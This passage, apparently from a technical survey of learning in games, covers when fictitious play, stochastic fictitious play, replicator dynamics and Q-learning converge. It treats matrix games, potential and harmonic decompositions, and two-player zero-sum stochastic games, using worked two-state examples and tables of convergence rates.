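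If a − b and c − d have the same sign, we can rescale payoffs to make the two differences equal, so the game has an exact potential. If they have opposite signs, we can rescale payoffs so that the differences add up to zero, which gives the players the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. Fictitious play depends only on best replies, which this rescaling doesn't change, so it converges in both cases. If a and b are equal but not zero, the row player always prefers the same row, and play converges trivially.

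This leaves games in which a player's own action never affects their own payoff. *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (1996), by Dov Monderer and Aner Sela, gives a two-by-two game in which fictitious play fails if players may break ties as they like. Moon notes that Miyasawa had assumed a particular tie-breaking rule.

Ties can prevent convergence. Suppose the row player always gets zero and the column player gets 1 for matching the row player's number. Every choice is a best reply for the row player, who might choose row 1 until its share p reaches 3/4, then row 2 until p falls to 1/4, and so on forever. The column player chooses column 1 whenever p is above 1/2. In the long run, column 1's share is only 5/8 each time p reaches 3/4, but an equilibrium with p = 3/4 requires a share of 1. The frequencies therefore do not converge to the set of equilibria. If the row player always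 broke ties in favour of the same row, the frequencies would converge.

*Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* (Berger, 2003) proves that continuous-time fictitious play also converges in games where one player has two actions and the other has any number n, assuming that no player ever gets equal payoffs from two actions against the same action of the opponent. The proof draws play in a plane. The horizontal coordinate p is the probability that the two-action player chooses row 1, and the vertical coordinate D is the payoff advantage of row 1 over row 2. When D is positive, p rises, and when D is negative, p falls. D moves towards its value against the other player's current best reply, which depends only on p. The position in the plane therefore determines the direction of motion, so paths cannot cross.

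A path that did not converge would have to circle clockwise and close in on some polygon. Suppose that the polygon has four edges and that the second player switches actions at p = s. Let the polygon cross the line p = s at height y above the horizontal axis and at depth z below it. Comparing similar triangles gives z/y > (1 − s)/s on the left side but z/y < (1 − s)/s on the right, so no such polygon exists. Berger shows that a polygon with more edges would imply one with four. *Fictitious play in 2 X n games* (Berger, 2005) extends the theorem to discrete rounds.

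The number of players and actions alone cannot guarantee more than this, because Shapley's game has only two players with three actions each, and Jordan's game has only three players with two actions each.

### Stochastic fictitious play in four classes of games

In ordinary fictitious play, the frequencies can converge to a mixed equilibrium even though the players' behaviour cannot. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced stochastic fictitious play, in which a random shock changes the payoff of each action before every round. Players still best-respond to the others' past frequencies, but the shocks make their choices random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with those frequencies. If the frequencies converge, so do the choice probabilities, and the limit is a smoothed equilibrium.

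Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove convergence with probability one, from any initial choices, in four classes of games. The shocks must be independent across rounds and players, have a density that is positive everywhere, and make the choice probabilities continuously differentiable in the payoffs. The results differ in strength:

- *Symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy.* A mixed strategy x* is evolutionarily stable if, against every nearby strategy x, it earns more than x earns against itself. Here members of one group meet in pairs and respond to the group's pooled past play. Their frequencies converge to the only smoothed equilibrium. An example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 2 and a loss costs 1.
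- *Two-player zero-sum games.* The frequencies converge to the only smoothed equilibrium.
- *Potential games.* If the distribution of the shocks is smooth enough, the frequencies approach a connected set of smoothed equilibria. Under a further regularity condition, they converge to a single stable one, which rules out the saddle points at which ordinary fictitious play can end.
- *Supermodular games.* The actions have an order, and a higher action becomes more attractive when the others choose higher actions. The frequencies converge if there is only one smoothed equilibrium. They also converge to a smoothed equilibrium if the strategy space has at most two dimensions, as it does for two players with two actions each.

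In larger supermodular games with several smoothed equilibria, the theorem does not rule out that play approaches one of the surfaces between the basins of attraction. Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example with five or more players in a ring, each of whom wants to match the next. If the shocks are concentrated enough around zero, the smooth system has a cycle on the surface between its two stable equilibria. Michel Benaïm conjectured that noise always drives play off such surfaces. A proof would complete the result for supermodular games.

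For the other three classes, the proof replaces the shocks with a penalty. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a player who faces random shocks chooses with the same probabilities as one who maximises expected payoff minus a convex penalty on the mixed strategy. Not every such penalty can be reproduced by shocks; the log-barrier penalty with four or more actions, for example, cannot. With the penalties in place, the potential minus the players' penalties is a Lyapunov function in a potential game. In a zero-sum game, the duality gap with the penalties included is a Lyapunov function, and it has a single minimum because it is strictly convex.

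The penalty therefore selects one point even if the zero-sum game has many equilibria. In Moon's two-row game, the row player's frequencies never settle under ordinary fictitious play, but they converge to one half under stochastic fictitious play with independent shocks from the same distribution for every action. The game is unchanged when we swap the two rows and swap the first two columns, so its only smoothed equilibrium must have the same symmetry.

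Play also converges if we start with a game in any of the four classes and add a bonus or penalty that depends only on a player's own action. This may change the Nash equilibria, but it has the same effect as a change in the distribution of the shocks. The shocks do not make play converge in every game, however. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) proved that in Jordan's game stochastic fictitious play converges with probability zero for a robust range of parameters.

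### Splitting a game into potential and harmonic parts

In 2011 Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game and a game in which no player's own action affects their own payoff. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all unilateral deviations cancel at every pure profile α:

Σᵢ Σ_b [uᵢ(b, α₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(α)] = 0.

The split into potential and harmonic parts is easy to compute for two players with two actions each. Suppose both choose A or B. If they match, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 2, and otherwise both get 0. Starting from (A,A), the players take turns switching actions, column player first, until they return to (A,A). The switching player's payoff changes by −2, 4, −2 and 4, which adds up to 4, while in a potential game the sum would be zero. The harmonic part is the average change, 1 per step, and the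 potential part is the remainder, −3, 3, −3 and 3.

| | Original game | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players match | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Players differ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The potential part is a coordination game and the harmonic part is matching pennies with smaller stakes. Some zero-sum games are not harmonic, and some harmonic games are not zero-sum.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski prove in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (2024) that replicator dynamics is recurrent in every harmonic game, with any number of players: from almost every start, play keeps returning close to where it began. Under replicator dynamics, ln xᵢ(b) grows at the rate vᵢ(b) − uᵢ(x). Adding these rates over all actions and players gives the sum in the definition of a harmonic game, averaged over the current mixed profile, which is zero. The product of all the players'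 action probabilities therefore stays constant, as it does in matching pennies. No probability can approach zero, so the differences between each player's scores for different actions stay bounded, and the rest of the proof for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium carries over.

### Measuring how close a game is to a potential game

Since play converges in potential games and circles in harmonic ones, the relative size of the two parts might predict what happens in between. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, list the gains from all unilateral deviations, split the list into its potential part D_p and harmonic part D_h, and define

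potentialness = ‖D_p‖ / (‖D_p‖ + ‖D_h‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 1 for potential games and 0 for harmonic games. In the example above, the norms are 6 and 2, so the potentialness is 0.75. Shapley's game has 0.36 and versions of Jordan's game have between 0 and 0.5.

Bichler and colleagues drew a million random games for each of several combinations of numbers of players and actions. Average potentialness fell as the games grew, and among games of the same size, those with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict equilibrium. They then ran multiplicative weights from the uniform start on games with at least one strict equilibrium. The algorithm rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 but did in most games above 0.6. A run counted as converged only if every player was within a relative 10⁻⁸ of their best possible payoff by the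 end of 2,000 rounds, so slow convergence counted as failure.

With random starts, the average relationship was the same, but games with similar potentialness varied widely in their chance of convergence. Potentialness is therefore more useful for describing groups of games than for predicting play in a particular game.

One reason is that potentialness depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. Suppose the column player in the example gets s for matching instead of 2, with s between −4 and 4. The potentialness is then (4 + s)/8. For every positive s, the best replies are the same and matching is a strict equilibrium, yet potentialness ranges from just above 0.5 to 1. At s = −2, the column player prefers not to match and the potentialness is 0.25. Replicator dynamics circles there, as it does at s = −4, where potentialness is zero. Fictitious play converges for every s except 0, where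 the column player is always indifferent and ties can prevent convergence. It converges even at zero potentialness because its averages also converge in zero-sum games.

Bichler and colleagues also study auctions and contests. Multiplicative weights does not converge in the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. This auction has low potentialness and no pure equilibrium. Multiplicative weights does converge in first-price and second-price auctions, which have higher potentialness. Bichler and colleagues also mixed the two parts of each game in different proportions and found that play converged above a threshold of potentialness. The threshold differed between games and coincided with the appearance of a strict equilibrium, so the presence of a strict equilibrium would have predicted convergence equally well here.

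If bidders in the all-pay auction have private valuations, potentialness rises with the number of possible valuations. A pure equilibrium appears, and learning converges to it.

### What preferences alone can predict

The preference graph has a node for each pure profile. When two profiles differ only in one player's action, an arrow points to the one that player prefers, or arrows go both ways if the player is indifferent. The graph doesn't include the size of payoffs. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. In Shapley's game without ties, the only sink equilibrium is the set of six profiles in the cycle.

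A coordination game has one sink equilibrium for each of its strict equilibria. Biggar and Shames report that a two-player zero-sum game has exactly one sink equilibrium. To see why, suppose there were two, one containing (r, c) and the other (r′, c′). An arrow always joins profiles that differ in one player's action, so r and r′ must differ, as must c and c′. Otherwise an arrow would lead from one sink into the other. For the same reason, neither sink can contain (r′, c) or (r, c′). All arrows between the four profiles must then point into the sinks. If M is the row player's payoff, this means that

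M(r, c) > M(r′, c) > M(r′, c′) > M(r, c′) > M(r, c),

which is impossible.

This sink equilibrium determines the only attractor of replicator dynamics in the game, the set of all mixed profiles that put weight only on pure profiles in the sink. If the game has an interior equilibrium, as matching pennies does, the sink contains every pure profile and the attractor is the whole strategy space. The graph therefore shows which region play approaches, but not whether play converges within it.

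Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjectured that the sink equilibria determine the attractors of replicator dynamics in all games. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) recounts the disproof and shows which part of the conjecture still holds for FTRL in continuous time. If a set of mixed profiles is stable and attracts all nearby play, no player can gain by deviating from a pure profile in the set to one outside it. So if a sequence of profitable deviations leads from every pure profile to every other, only the whole strategy space can be an attractor.

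If we restrict each player to some of their actions, the resulting set of profiles attracts nearby play exactly when no arrow leaves it. For other sets, having no outgoing arrows is not enough. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two actions each in which no arrow leaves a certain set of profiles, yet play that starts arbitrarily close to the corresponding region drifts away. In such games, the size of the gains matters as well as their direction. Abbadi and colleagues also give a condition on payoffs that guarantees stability for any set of pure profiles.

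### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

Mixed equilibria are harder to learn than strict ones. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study players who move a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best reply in each round. The matrix J describes how each player's payoff gradient changes with all players' strategies. A player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero and its eigenvalues add up to zero, as in the proof for Jordan's game. If any eigenvalue has a nonzero real part, at least one has a positive real part, and some small deviations from the equilibrium grow. Players can therefore learn an interior mixed equilibrium only if all eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

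So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are imaginary for every positive-definite matrix H with one block per player. H represents the penalties that players might use. If a unique equilibrium lies in a region where this holds throughout, then for any choice of penalties, play that starts close enough to a smoothed equilibrium converges to it if η is small enough. Less smoothing brings the limit closer to the exact equilibrium but requires a smaller η, so the distance to the exact equilibrium shrinks like T^(−1/2) over T rounds. If the mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some penalties make the nearby smoothed equilibria unstable for every η once the smoothing is weak.

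In the matching example with payoffs 4 and s, the eigenvalues of J are ±4√s at the equilibrium where both players mix equally. If s is positive, they are real, so players leave the mixed equilibrium and coordinate. If s is negative, they are imaginary for every H, and players can learn to mix. The eigenvalues are also all imaginary in every two-player zero-sum game, because the two players' blocks of J are negative transposes of each other.

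So and Ma prove that an equilibrium in a uniformly stable region is also locally Pareto optimal in a strategic sense: no small joint change of strategies makes every player better off, ignoring the parts of each payoff that the player's own strategy does not affect. With s = 2, the mixed equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 2 and 1, and both would gain by moving towards A together. Strict equilibria need not have this property, and learning can lead players to the inefficient equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma.

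## Two-player zero-sum stochastic games

In the games so far, the players face the same payoffs in every round. In a stochastic game, their actions also influence which game they play next. Even if one player's gain is always the other's loss, players who estimate future payoffs separately may disagree about them, and the game they think they are playing is then no longer zero-sum. Simple learning rules still converge from any initial beliefs if play keeps visiting every state and the players value future payoffs slightly less than present ones.

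### States, policies and discounting

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. The game has finitely many states. In state s, each player chooses an action. If the pair of actions is a, player 2 pays player 1 r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A payoff k rounds later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected total payoff is the same if there is no discounting but the game ends after each round with probability 1 − γ.

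A stationary policy assigns one mixed strategy to each state, which the player uses there regardless of what happened earlier. Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary policies. Player 1's expected discounted total payoff from a state s is the same in all of these equilibria, and is written v\*(s). Stochastic games with more players or with payoffs that are not zero-sum also have stationary equilibria, but different equilibria can give a player different values.

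For example, suppose there are two states and γ is 1/2. In state 1, each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 and play stays in state 1. If they differ, both payoffs are 0 and play moves to state 2, which has no choices or payoffs and leads back to state 1.

### Why the payoff is not concave in a player's own policy

Let m be the probability that the coins match on any visit to state 1. State 2 is worth half as much as state 1, so player 1's payoff V from state 1 satisfies

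V = m(1 + V/2) + (1 − m)·V/4,  which gives  V = 4m/(3 − m).

Suppose player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 then gets 2 by always showing heads and 0 by always showing tails. Tossing a coin in every round gives 0.8, which is less than the average of the two, so the payoff is not concave in player 1's policy. A match gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and keeps play in the state where player 1 can win again, so matching more often raises the total payoff more than proportionally.

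In a finite game, a player's payoff is linear in their own mixing probabilities. This linearity fails in a stochastic game because a policy also affects how often play reaches each state. Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem on payoffs that are concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's therefore does not apply to policies.

One could treat each pure policy as an action in a single large matrix game, but a game with 2 actions in each of 20 states has over a million pure policies. A player who picks a pure policy at random once and keeps it also behaves differently from one who randomises in every round. In the example, against an opponent who always shows heads, the player who keeps one policy gets 1 on average and the player who randomises every round gets 0.8.

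### Shapley's value iteration

Shapley avoided this problem by looking at one state at a time. If the players knew the value v of every state, they would only have to solve a one-round game at the current state. The payoffs of this auxiliary stage game are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Q does not depend on the players' current mixing probabilities, so this is an ordinary matrix game. Value iteration starts from any guess for v, replaces v(s) by the value of the auxiliary stage game at s, and repeats.

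In the example, a match is worth 1 + v(1)/2 to player 1 and a mismatch is worth v(2)/2. Both players mix equally in equilibrium, so the new v(1) is the average of these two numbers, and the new v(2) is v(1)/2. Starting from v(1) = v(2) = 0 gives the following estimates.

| Iteration | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
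| 3 | 0.719 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.359 | 0.042 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each update multiplies the largest error in the estimates of v by at most γ. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the payoffs of the auxiliary stage games are within γe of their true values. A strategy that guarantees some amount in one matrix game guarantees at least that amount minus γe in any game whose payoffs differ by at most γe. The values of the two games therefore differ by at most γe, so the new estimates are within γe of the truth. The convergence proofs for learning rules depend on this contraction property.

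Value iteration computes an equilibrium. It requires solving a matrix game for every state in every iteration, and the players must know that their interests are exactly opposed. Michael Littman's Minimax-Q algorithm (1994) uses observed transitions instead of transition probabilities, but it has the same two requirements.

### Fast best responses and slow values

Players who best-respond in the auxiliary stage games face payoffs that change as they learn, because the value of a state depends on how they will play there. In two-timescale learning, players update their beliefs about strategies quickly and their estimates of future value slowly, so the auxiliary stage games stay almost fixed while the beliefs adjust.

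Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study continuous-time dynamics in which the players' mixed strategies in every state move towards best replies in the auxiliary stage game. The estimated value of a state is the average of the auxiliary game's payoffs up to time t, so it changes at a rate of order 1/t. If the payoffs were fixed, the duality gap V would satisfy dV/dt = −V. Because the payoffs change with the value estimates, there is an extra term of order 1/t, and the gap falls to order 1/t. The value estimates therefore follow Shapley's iteration more and more closely, and play converges to the set of equilibria.

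Both players use the same estimate of a state's value, which keeps the auxiliary stage games zero-sum. Real opponents would have to agree on this number. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, remove the shared estimate. Each player keeps a belief about the opponent's mixed strategy in each state and a private estimate Qᵢ of their own payoffs in the auxiliary stage games. When play visits state s for the c-th time, each player

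- plays a best reply to the belief about the opponent at s, using Qᵢ(s, ·) as payoffs;
- moves that belief a fraction α_c of the way towards the action the opponent just played;
- moves every Qᵢ(s, a) a fraction β_c of the way towards rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·vᵢ(s′).

Here vᵢ(s′) is what player i expects to get from a best reply at s′, given the current beliefs. The fractions β_c shrink faster than α_c. With a single state and γ = 0, the rule is ordinary fictitious play.

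### Estimates that do not add up to zero

Each player forms their estimate by assuming that they will best-respond and the opponent will not, so the two estimates can be jointly too optimistic. Suppose that in state 1 of the example, player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.8, and player 2 believes that player 1 shows heads with probability 0.7. If both still estimate future payoffs as zero, player 1 plans to show heads and expects a payoff of 0.8, while player 2 plans to show tails and expects a payoff of −0.3. The estimates add up to 0.5, which is the duality gap of the two beliefs.

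If both players now fully update their payoffs, player 1 values a match at 1 + 0.8/2 = 1.4 and player 2 at −1 − 0.3/2 = −1.15, so the game they think they are playing is no longer zero-sum. This could be a problem, since fictitious play can cycle forever in games that are not zero-sum.

Sayin and colleagues solve the problem with a new Lyapunov function. Let W(s) be the sum of the two players' estimates v₁(s) + v₂(s), and let D be the largest amount, in absolute value, by which Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) differs from zero at any action pair a. On the fast timescale, Q₁ and Q₂ are nearly constant. As in Shapley's game, W then changes at a rate equal to the players' total payoff at the current best replies, minus W. That total is at most D, so

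dW/dt ≤ D − W,

and W ends up no higher than about D. The Lyapunov function is the amount by which W exceeds λD, or zero if it does not, where λ is slightly above 1. When the game is exactly zero-sum, D is zero and this is the usual duality gap. W also cannot be below −D, because best replies earn at least as much as the strategies in the players' beliefs.

The contraction happens on the slow timescale, where the players update Q₁ and Q₂. The immediate payoffs cancel in the sum Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) because player 2 loses what player 1 gains, so the sum moves towards γ times the expected value of W at the next state. Since W is at most about λ times the largest D in any state, the sums shrink by a factor of about λγ each time every state has had enough updates. Sayin and colleagues choose λ so that λγ is below 1, which makes D go to zero in every state.

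W then goes to zero too. Player 1's estimate v₁(s) is never below the value of the matrix game Q₁(s, ·) and exceeds it by at most W + D. In the long run, each player therefore carries out Shapley's iteration in small steps with vanishing errors, without solving a matrix game or knowing that the game is zero-sum. By a second use of the contraction property, Q₁ and Q₂ converge to their equilibrium values.

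Play visits states at irregular times, so the entries of Q do not all change together. In 1994 John Tsitsiklis showed how to prove convergence anyway. If all errors are at most e, then after enough updates of every entry they are all at most slightly more than γe, and repeating the argument from each smaller bound shows that the errors shrink to zero. Every entry must be updated infinitely often, but not at any particular frequency.

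### The theorem with probability one

Sayin and colleagues prove convergence under three conditions:

- With probability one, play visits every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes α_c and β_c go to zero, and each has an infinite sum.
- The ratio β_c/α_c goes to zero.

Then the players' beliefs converge with probability one to a stationary equilibrium, and their payoff estimates converge to the equilibrium payoffs. This holds for any initial beliefs and however the players break ties. The result requires no condition on the sum of the squared steps, because the players know the transition probabilities and there is no noise to average out.

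The theorem states that beliefs converge to a single equilibrium, but the proof only shows that they approach the set of equilibria. Moon's two-row game is a counterexample to the stronger statement. We can treat it as a stochastic game with one state, where the future adds the same amount to all payoffs and so does not affect best replies. With α_c = 1/(c + 1) and β_c of order 1/(c ln c), the three conditions hold and the players follow ordinary fictitious play, so the row player's frequencies never settle. Even when beliefs converge, the players' actual choices can keep cycling, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

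The condition on β_c/α_c is needed for the proof, which treats values as constant while strategies adjust. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves convergence in continuous time with much looser limits on the relative speeds of the strategy and value updates. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) allows both updates to run on a single timescale.

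Discounting matters more, because the errors no longer shrink when γ is 1. In 2007, Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman gave an example of a game with long-run average payoffs, two players, two states and two actions per state, in which a form of fictitious play need not converge to a stationary equilibrium. Fictitious play does converge in ordinary two-by-two games with suitable tie-breaking, so the changing state causes the failure.

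Convergence can also be extremely slow when γ is close to 1. Suppose that β_c = 1/c and that the beliefs about strategies have already settled. Each update then multiplies an error that is the same in every state by 1 − (1 − γ)/c, so the error falls like c^(−(1−γ)), which is 1/√c in the example, where γ = 1/2. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes about 10³⁰ visits. Step sizes that shrink more slowly can reduce this number greatly. With β_c = c^(−0.6), a single state and the same γ, halving the error takes a few thousand visits.

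The theorem is fairly robust to payoffs that are not exactly opposed. If the players' immediate payoffs sum to at most d in absolute value, the long-run error in Q is at most d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²), which is 12d for γ = 1/2 and about 56d for γ = 0.8.

### States that play stops visiting

Players update their estimates for a state only when play is there, so a mistaken estimate can survive if it makes them avoid the state. In the two-state example, suppose each player expects the other to show heads, and player 2 mistakenly believes at the start that state 2 costs 10. A mismatch then seems to cost 10/2 = 5, whereas matching in every round costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Player 2 therefore prefers to match, and so does player 1. Both show heads forever, play never reaches state 2, and player 2 never learns that it costs only 0.4. Player 2 pays 2 in total instead of the equilibrium value of 0.8.

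So we cannot simply drop the condition on visits. Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, suggest that when it fails, beliefs might converge to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything they observe but may be wrong about the rest. They leave this question open.

The condition holds if every state can be reached from every other within a fixed number of rounds, whatever the players do. This fails in the example because play stays in state 1 as long as the coins match. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* points out that if players occasionally choose actions at random, it is enough that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Random choices would produce mismatches in the example, and player 2 would discover the mistake.

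### Players who learn at different speeds

The proof also assumes that both players use the same step sizes. Sayin and Cetiner allow them to differ by a constant factor in the long run. Let d_α be the ratio of the smaller to the larger α, and d_β the same ratio for β, so both are 1 if the players learn equally fast. They prove convergence with probability one if

γ < d_α·d_β.

When one player's strategy moves more slowly than the other's, the payoffs in the calculation of dW/dt no longer cancel completely. Sayin and Cetiner therefore weight the two players' possible gains differently in the Lyapunov function. This gives a bound on W of D/d_α instead of D, up to a factor close to 1. Different speeds in the payoff estimates loosen the bound by a further factor of 1/d_β. The sums Q₁ + Q₂ are then multiplied by about γ/(d_α·d_β), which must be below 1 for them to shrink.

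In the two-state example, the bound allows one player to learn at 75% of the other's speed on both timescales, since 0.75² ≈ 0.56 is above 1/2, but not at 70%. With γ = 0.99, the speeds would have to be almost identical. The bound is sufficient for convergence, but it comes from the proof, and Sayin and Cetiner do not give a game in which learning fails when it is violated. A repeated matrix game has no future value to estimate, so the bound disappears and fictitious play converges for any fixed ratio of speeds.

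*Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) lets the players use different learning rules. One may know the transition probabilities while the other has to learn them, and one may see every action of the opponent while the other sees only some or none. Their beliefs still converge to an equilibrium, or close to one if they experiment, provided that every state remains reachable. The proof requires a small enough discount factor only if the players' step sizes differ.

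### Learning from payoffs alone

Players who do not know the payoffs or transition probabilities can learn from experience. After each round, each player updates only the entry Qᵢ(s, a) for the actions just played, using the payoff received and the estimated value of the next state. To try every action, players choose at random with a small probability ε. Sayin and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the players' beliefs approach a profile in which nobody can gain more than a constant times ε. The squared steps must now have a finite sum because the observed transitions are random. β_c must also stay small relative to α_c, even for action pairs that occur in only a small fraction of visits.

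The constant can be large. In the two-state example, the bound on the possible gain is 288ε. No player can gain more than 2 in this game, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.7%. The actual error may be much smaller. In a simulation with three states, four actions per player and γ = 0.8, Sayin and colleagues used ε = 2%, and the value estimates approached the equilibrium values, though more slowly and with more noise than when players knew the game.

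Decentralized Q-learning, which Sayin and others proposed in 2021, needs even less information. Players see only the state and their own payoffs, and may not know that they have an opponent. Each keeps an estimate qᵢ(s, a) of the payoff of every action of their own and chooses actions by the logit rule with noise level τ. After playing a, the player updates

qᵢ(s, a) ← qᵢ(s, a) + (α/x(a))·[payoff + γ·vᵢ(s′) − qᵢ(s, a)],

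where x(a) is the probability with which the player chose a. Rare actions receive fewer but larger updates, so on average all estimates move at the same speed. The player adjusts vᵢ(s) more slowly, towards the average of qᵢ(s, ·) under the current strategy.

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* reports that the value estimates end up within a constant times τ of the equilibrium values with probability one, if the estimates stay bounded, which players can ensure by limiting the size of their steps. In the two-state example the constant is about 14, so at τ = 0.01 the estimates end up within about 0.14 of the equilibrium values. Weighted averages of the players' strategies also come close to equilibrium. Lowering τ slowly enough removes the remaining error, but random choices then become rare, and convergence requires that play can reach every state whatever the players do. The two-state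 example does not meet this condition.

### Policy gradient with unequal steps

Instead of estimating auxiliary stage games, players can adjust their policies directly in the direction that raises their own discounted payoff fastest. A player's payoff is not concave in their own policy, but if the opponent's policy is fixed and play keeps reaching every state, a policy that no small change can improve is still a best reply. The difficulty is that the opponent's policy also changes during learning.

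In the two-state example, let p and q be the probabilities with which the players show heads, and let X = 2p − 1 and Y = 2q − 1. The coins match with probability (1 + XY)/2, so player 1 wants to raise XY and player 2 wants to lower it. With step sizes η₁ and η₂, gradient play gives

X′ = X + η₁gY,  Y′ = Y − η₂gX,

where g is positive and depends on the current policies. Away from the edges, the quantity X²/η₁ + Y²/η₂ grows by the factor 1 + g²η₁η₂ in every step. The players' current policies therefore spiral away from equilibrium for any choice of step sizes.

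Unequal steps help in a different way. If player 1's steps are much smaller, play spirals outwards until player 2's policy reaches an edge, and player 1's X then swings between about −√(η₁/η₂) and √(η₁/η₂). If η₁ is a hundredth of η₂, p stays between 0.45 and 0.55 while q swings between 0 and 1. Player 1's policy then guarantees a payoff of at least about 0.71, compared with the equilibrium value of 0.8. With equal steps, both policies swing across the whole range.

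In 2020, Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich proved a rate of convergence for independent policy gradient with unequal steps. They consider games that end after a random number of rounds and start again, so that players can revise their policies between games. Arslantas and colleagues note that the difference in learning speed is important for that proof but an obstacle in their own. The drawback of unequal steps is that opponents have to agree on who learns slowly, which *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* describes as an implicit form of coordination.

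### How fast current policies converge

Both players' current policies converge only if the learning rule counteracts the outward spiral. The remedies from matrix games also work in stochastic games. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved convergence rates for an optimistic version of gradient play, and Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi did so for extra-gradient steps with an entropy penalty. Both results require the players to know, exactly or accurately enough, what their current policies would earn in the future. To learn this by playing, they have to keep their policies fixed for many rounds at agreed times.

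Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, combined logit-style best responses with value iteration. Both players follow the same rule and need only their own payoffs. They also bounded how many rounds the current policies need to get close to equilibrium. Zhang compares the rates for players who see only their own payoffs and the state. The table ignores logarithmic factors and, in its last column, constants that depend on the game.

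| Year of the result | What the guarantee covers | Duality gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| 2023 | All rounds at once, with high probability | just slower than t^(−1/9) | over 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | Final policies, on average over runs | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| 2026 | All rounds at once, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |

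The rules from 2021 and 2024 need the number of rounds fixed in advance, while the other two can run indefinitely. The exponent 1/4 in Zhang's result cannot be improved in general, at least for the root mean square gap. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues for matrix games also applies to stochastic games.

Zhang's rule uses the log-barrier penalty and, unlike earlier rules, separates estimating the states' values from updating the auxiliary stage games. A fast moving average estimates each state's current value. The players hold the values in their stage games fixed until play has visited every state at least once, and then move them towards the averages by a limited amount. Without this delay, the game at a rarely visited state could change many times between two visits. The players also lower the penalty more slowly while the values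 in their stage games are far from the averages.

Both players calculate the same estimates, so the problem of estimates that do not add up to zero does not arise. They start from the same values, see the same states, and can each work out player 1's payoff from their own. They therefore share an estimate, as in Leslie and colleagues' work, without communicating during play, but they must know that the game is zero-sum and agree on how to start. If a player uses Zhang's rule against a different kind of opponent whose policy converges, the player's payoff still approaches that of a best reply to that policy.

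Like the rules from 2021 and 2023, Zhang's rule requires a strong condition on visits to states. For every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other must be at most some finite L. The two-state example violates this, because play never reaches state 2 if both players always show heads. If a match also led to state 2 with probability 1/10, L would be 10 and the theorem would apply. The condition is stronger than the one for fictitious play with random experimentation, which only requires that some sequence of actions connect the states. The players do not have to know L. The bound on the gap grows like (L + 1)^(1/4) and like (1 − γ)^(−9/4). The second factor is about 5 for γ = 1/2 and over 30,000 for γ = 0.99.

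## Identical-interest stochastic games and Markov potential games

In an identical-interest stochastic game, all players receive the same payoff in every round. Unlike in zero-sum stochastic games, a player's value can differ between stationary equilibria, and Shapley's value iteration does not in general shrink the errors in the players' estimates. The players' estimates of future payoffs also affect which equilibrium they reach. Learning still converges, because the common payoff rises almost without interruption. This argument extends in part to Markov potential games, where players' payoffs may differ, but whenever one player alone changes policy, a single function changes by the same amount as that player's expected total payoff.

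### Two equilibria with different values

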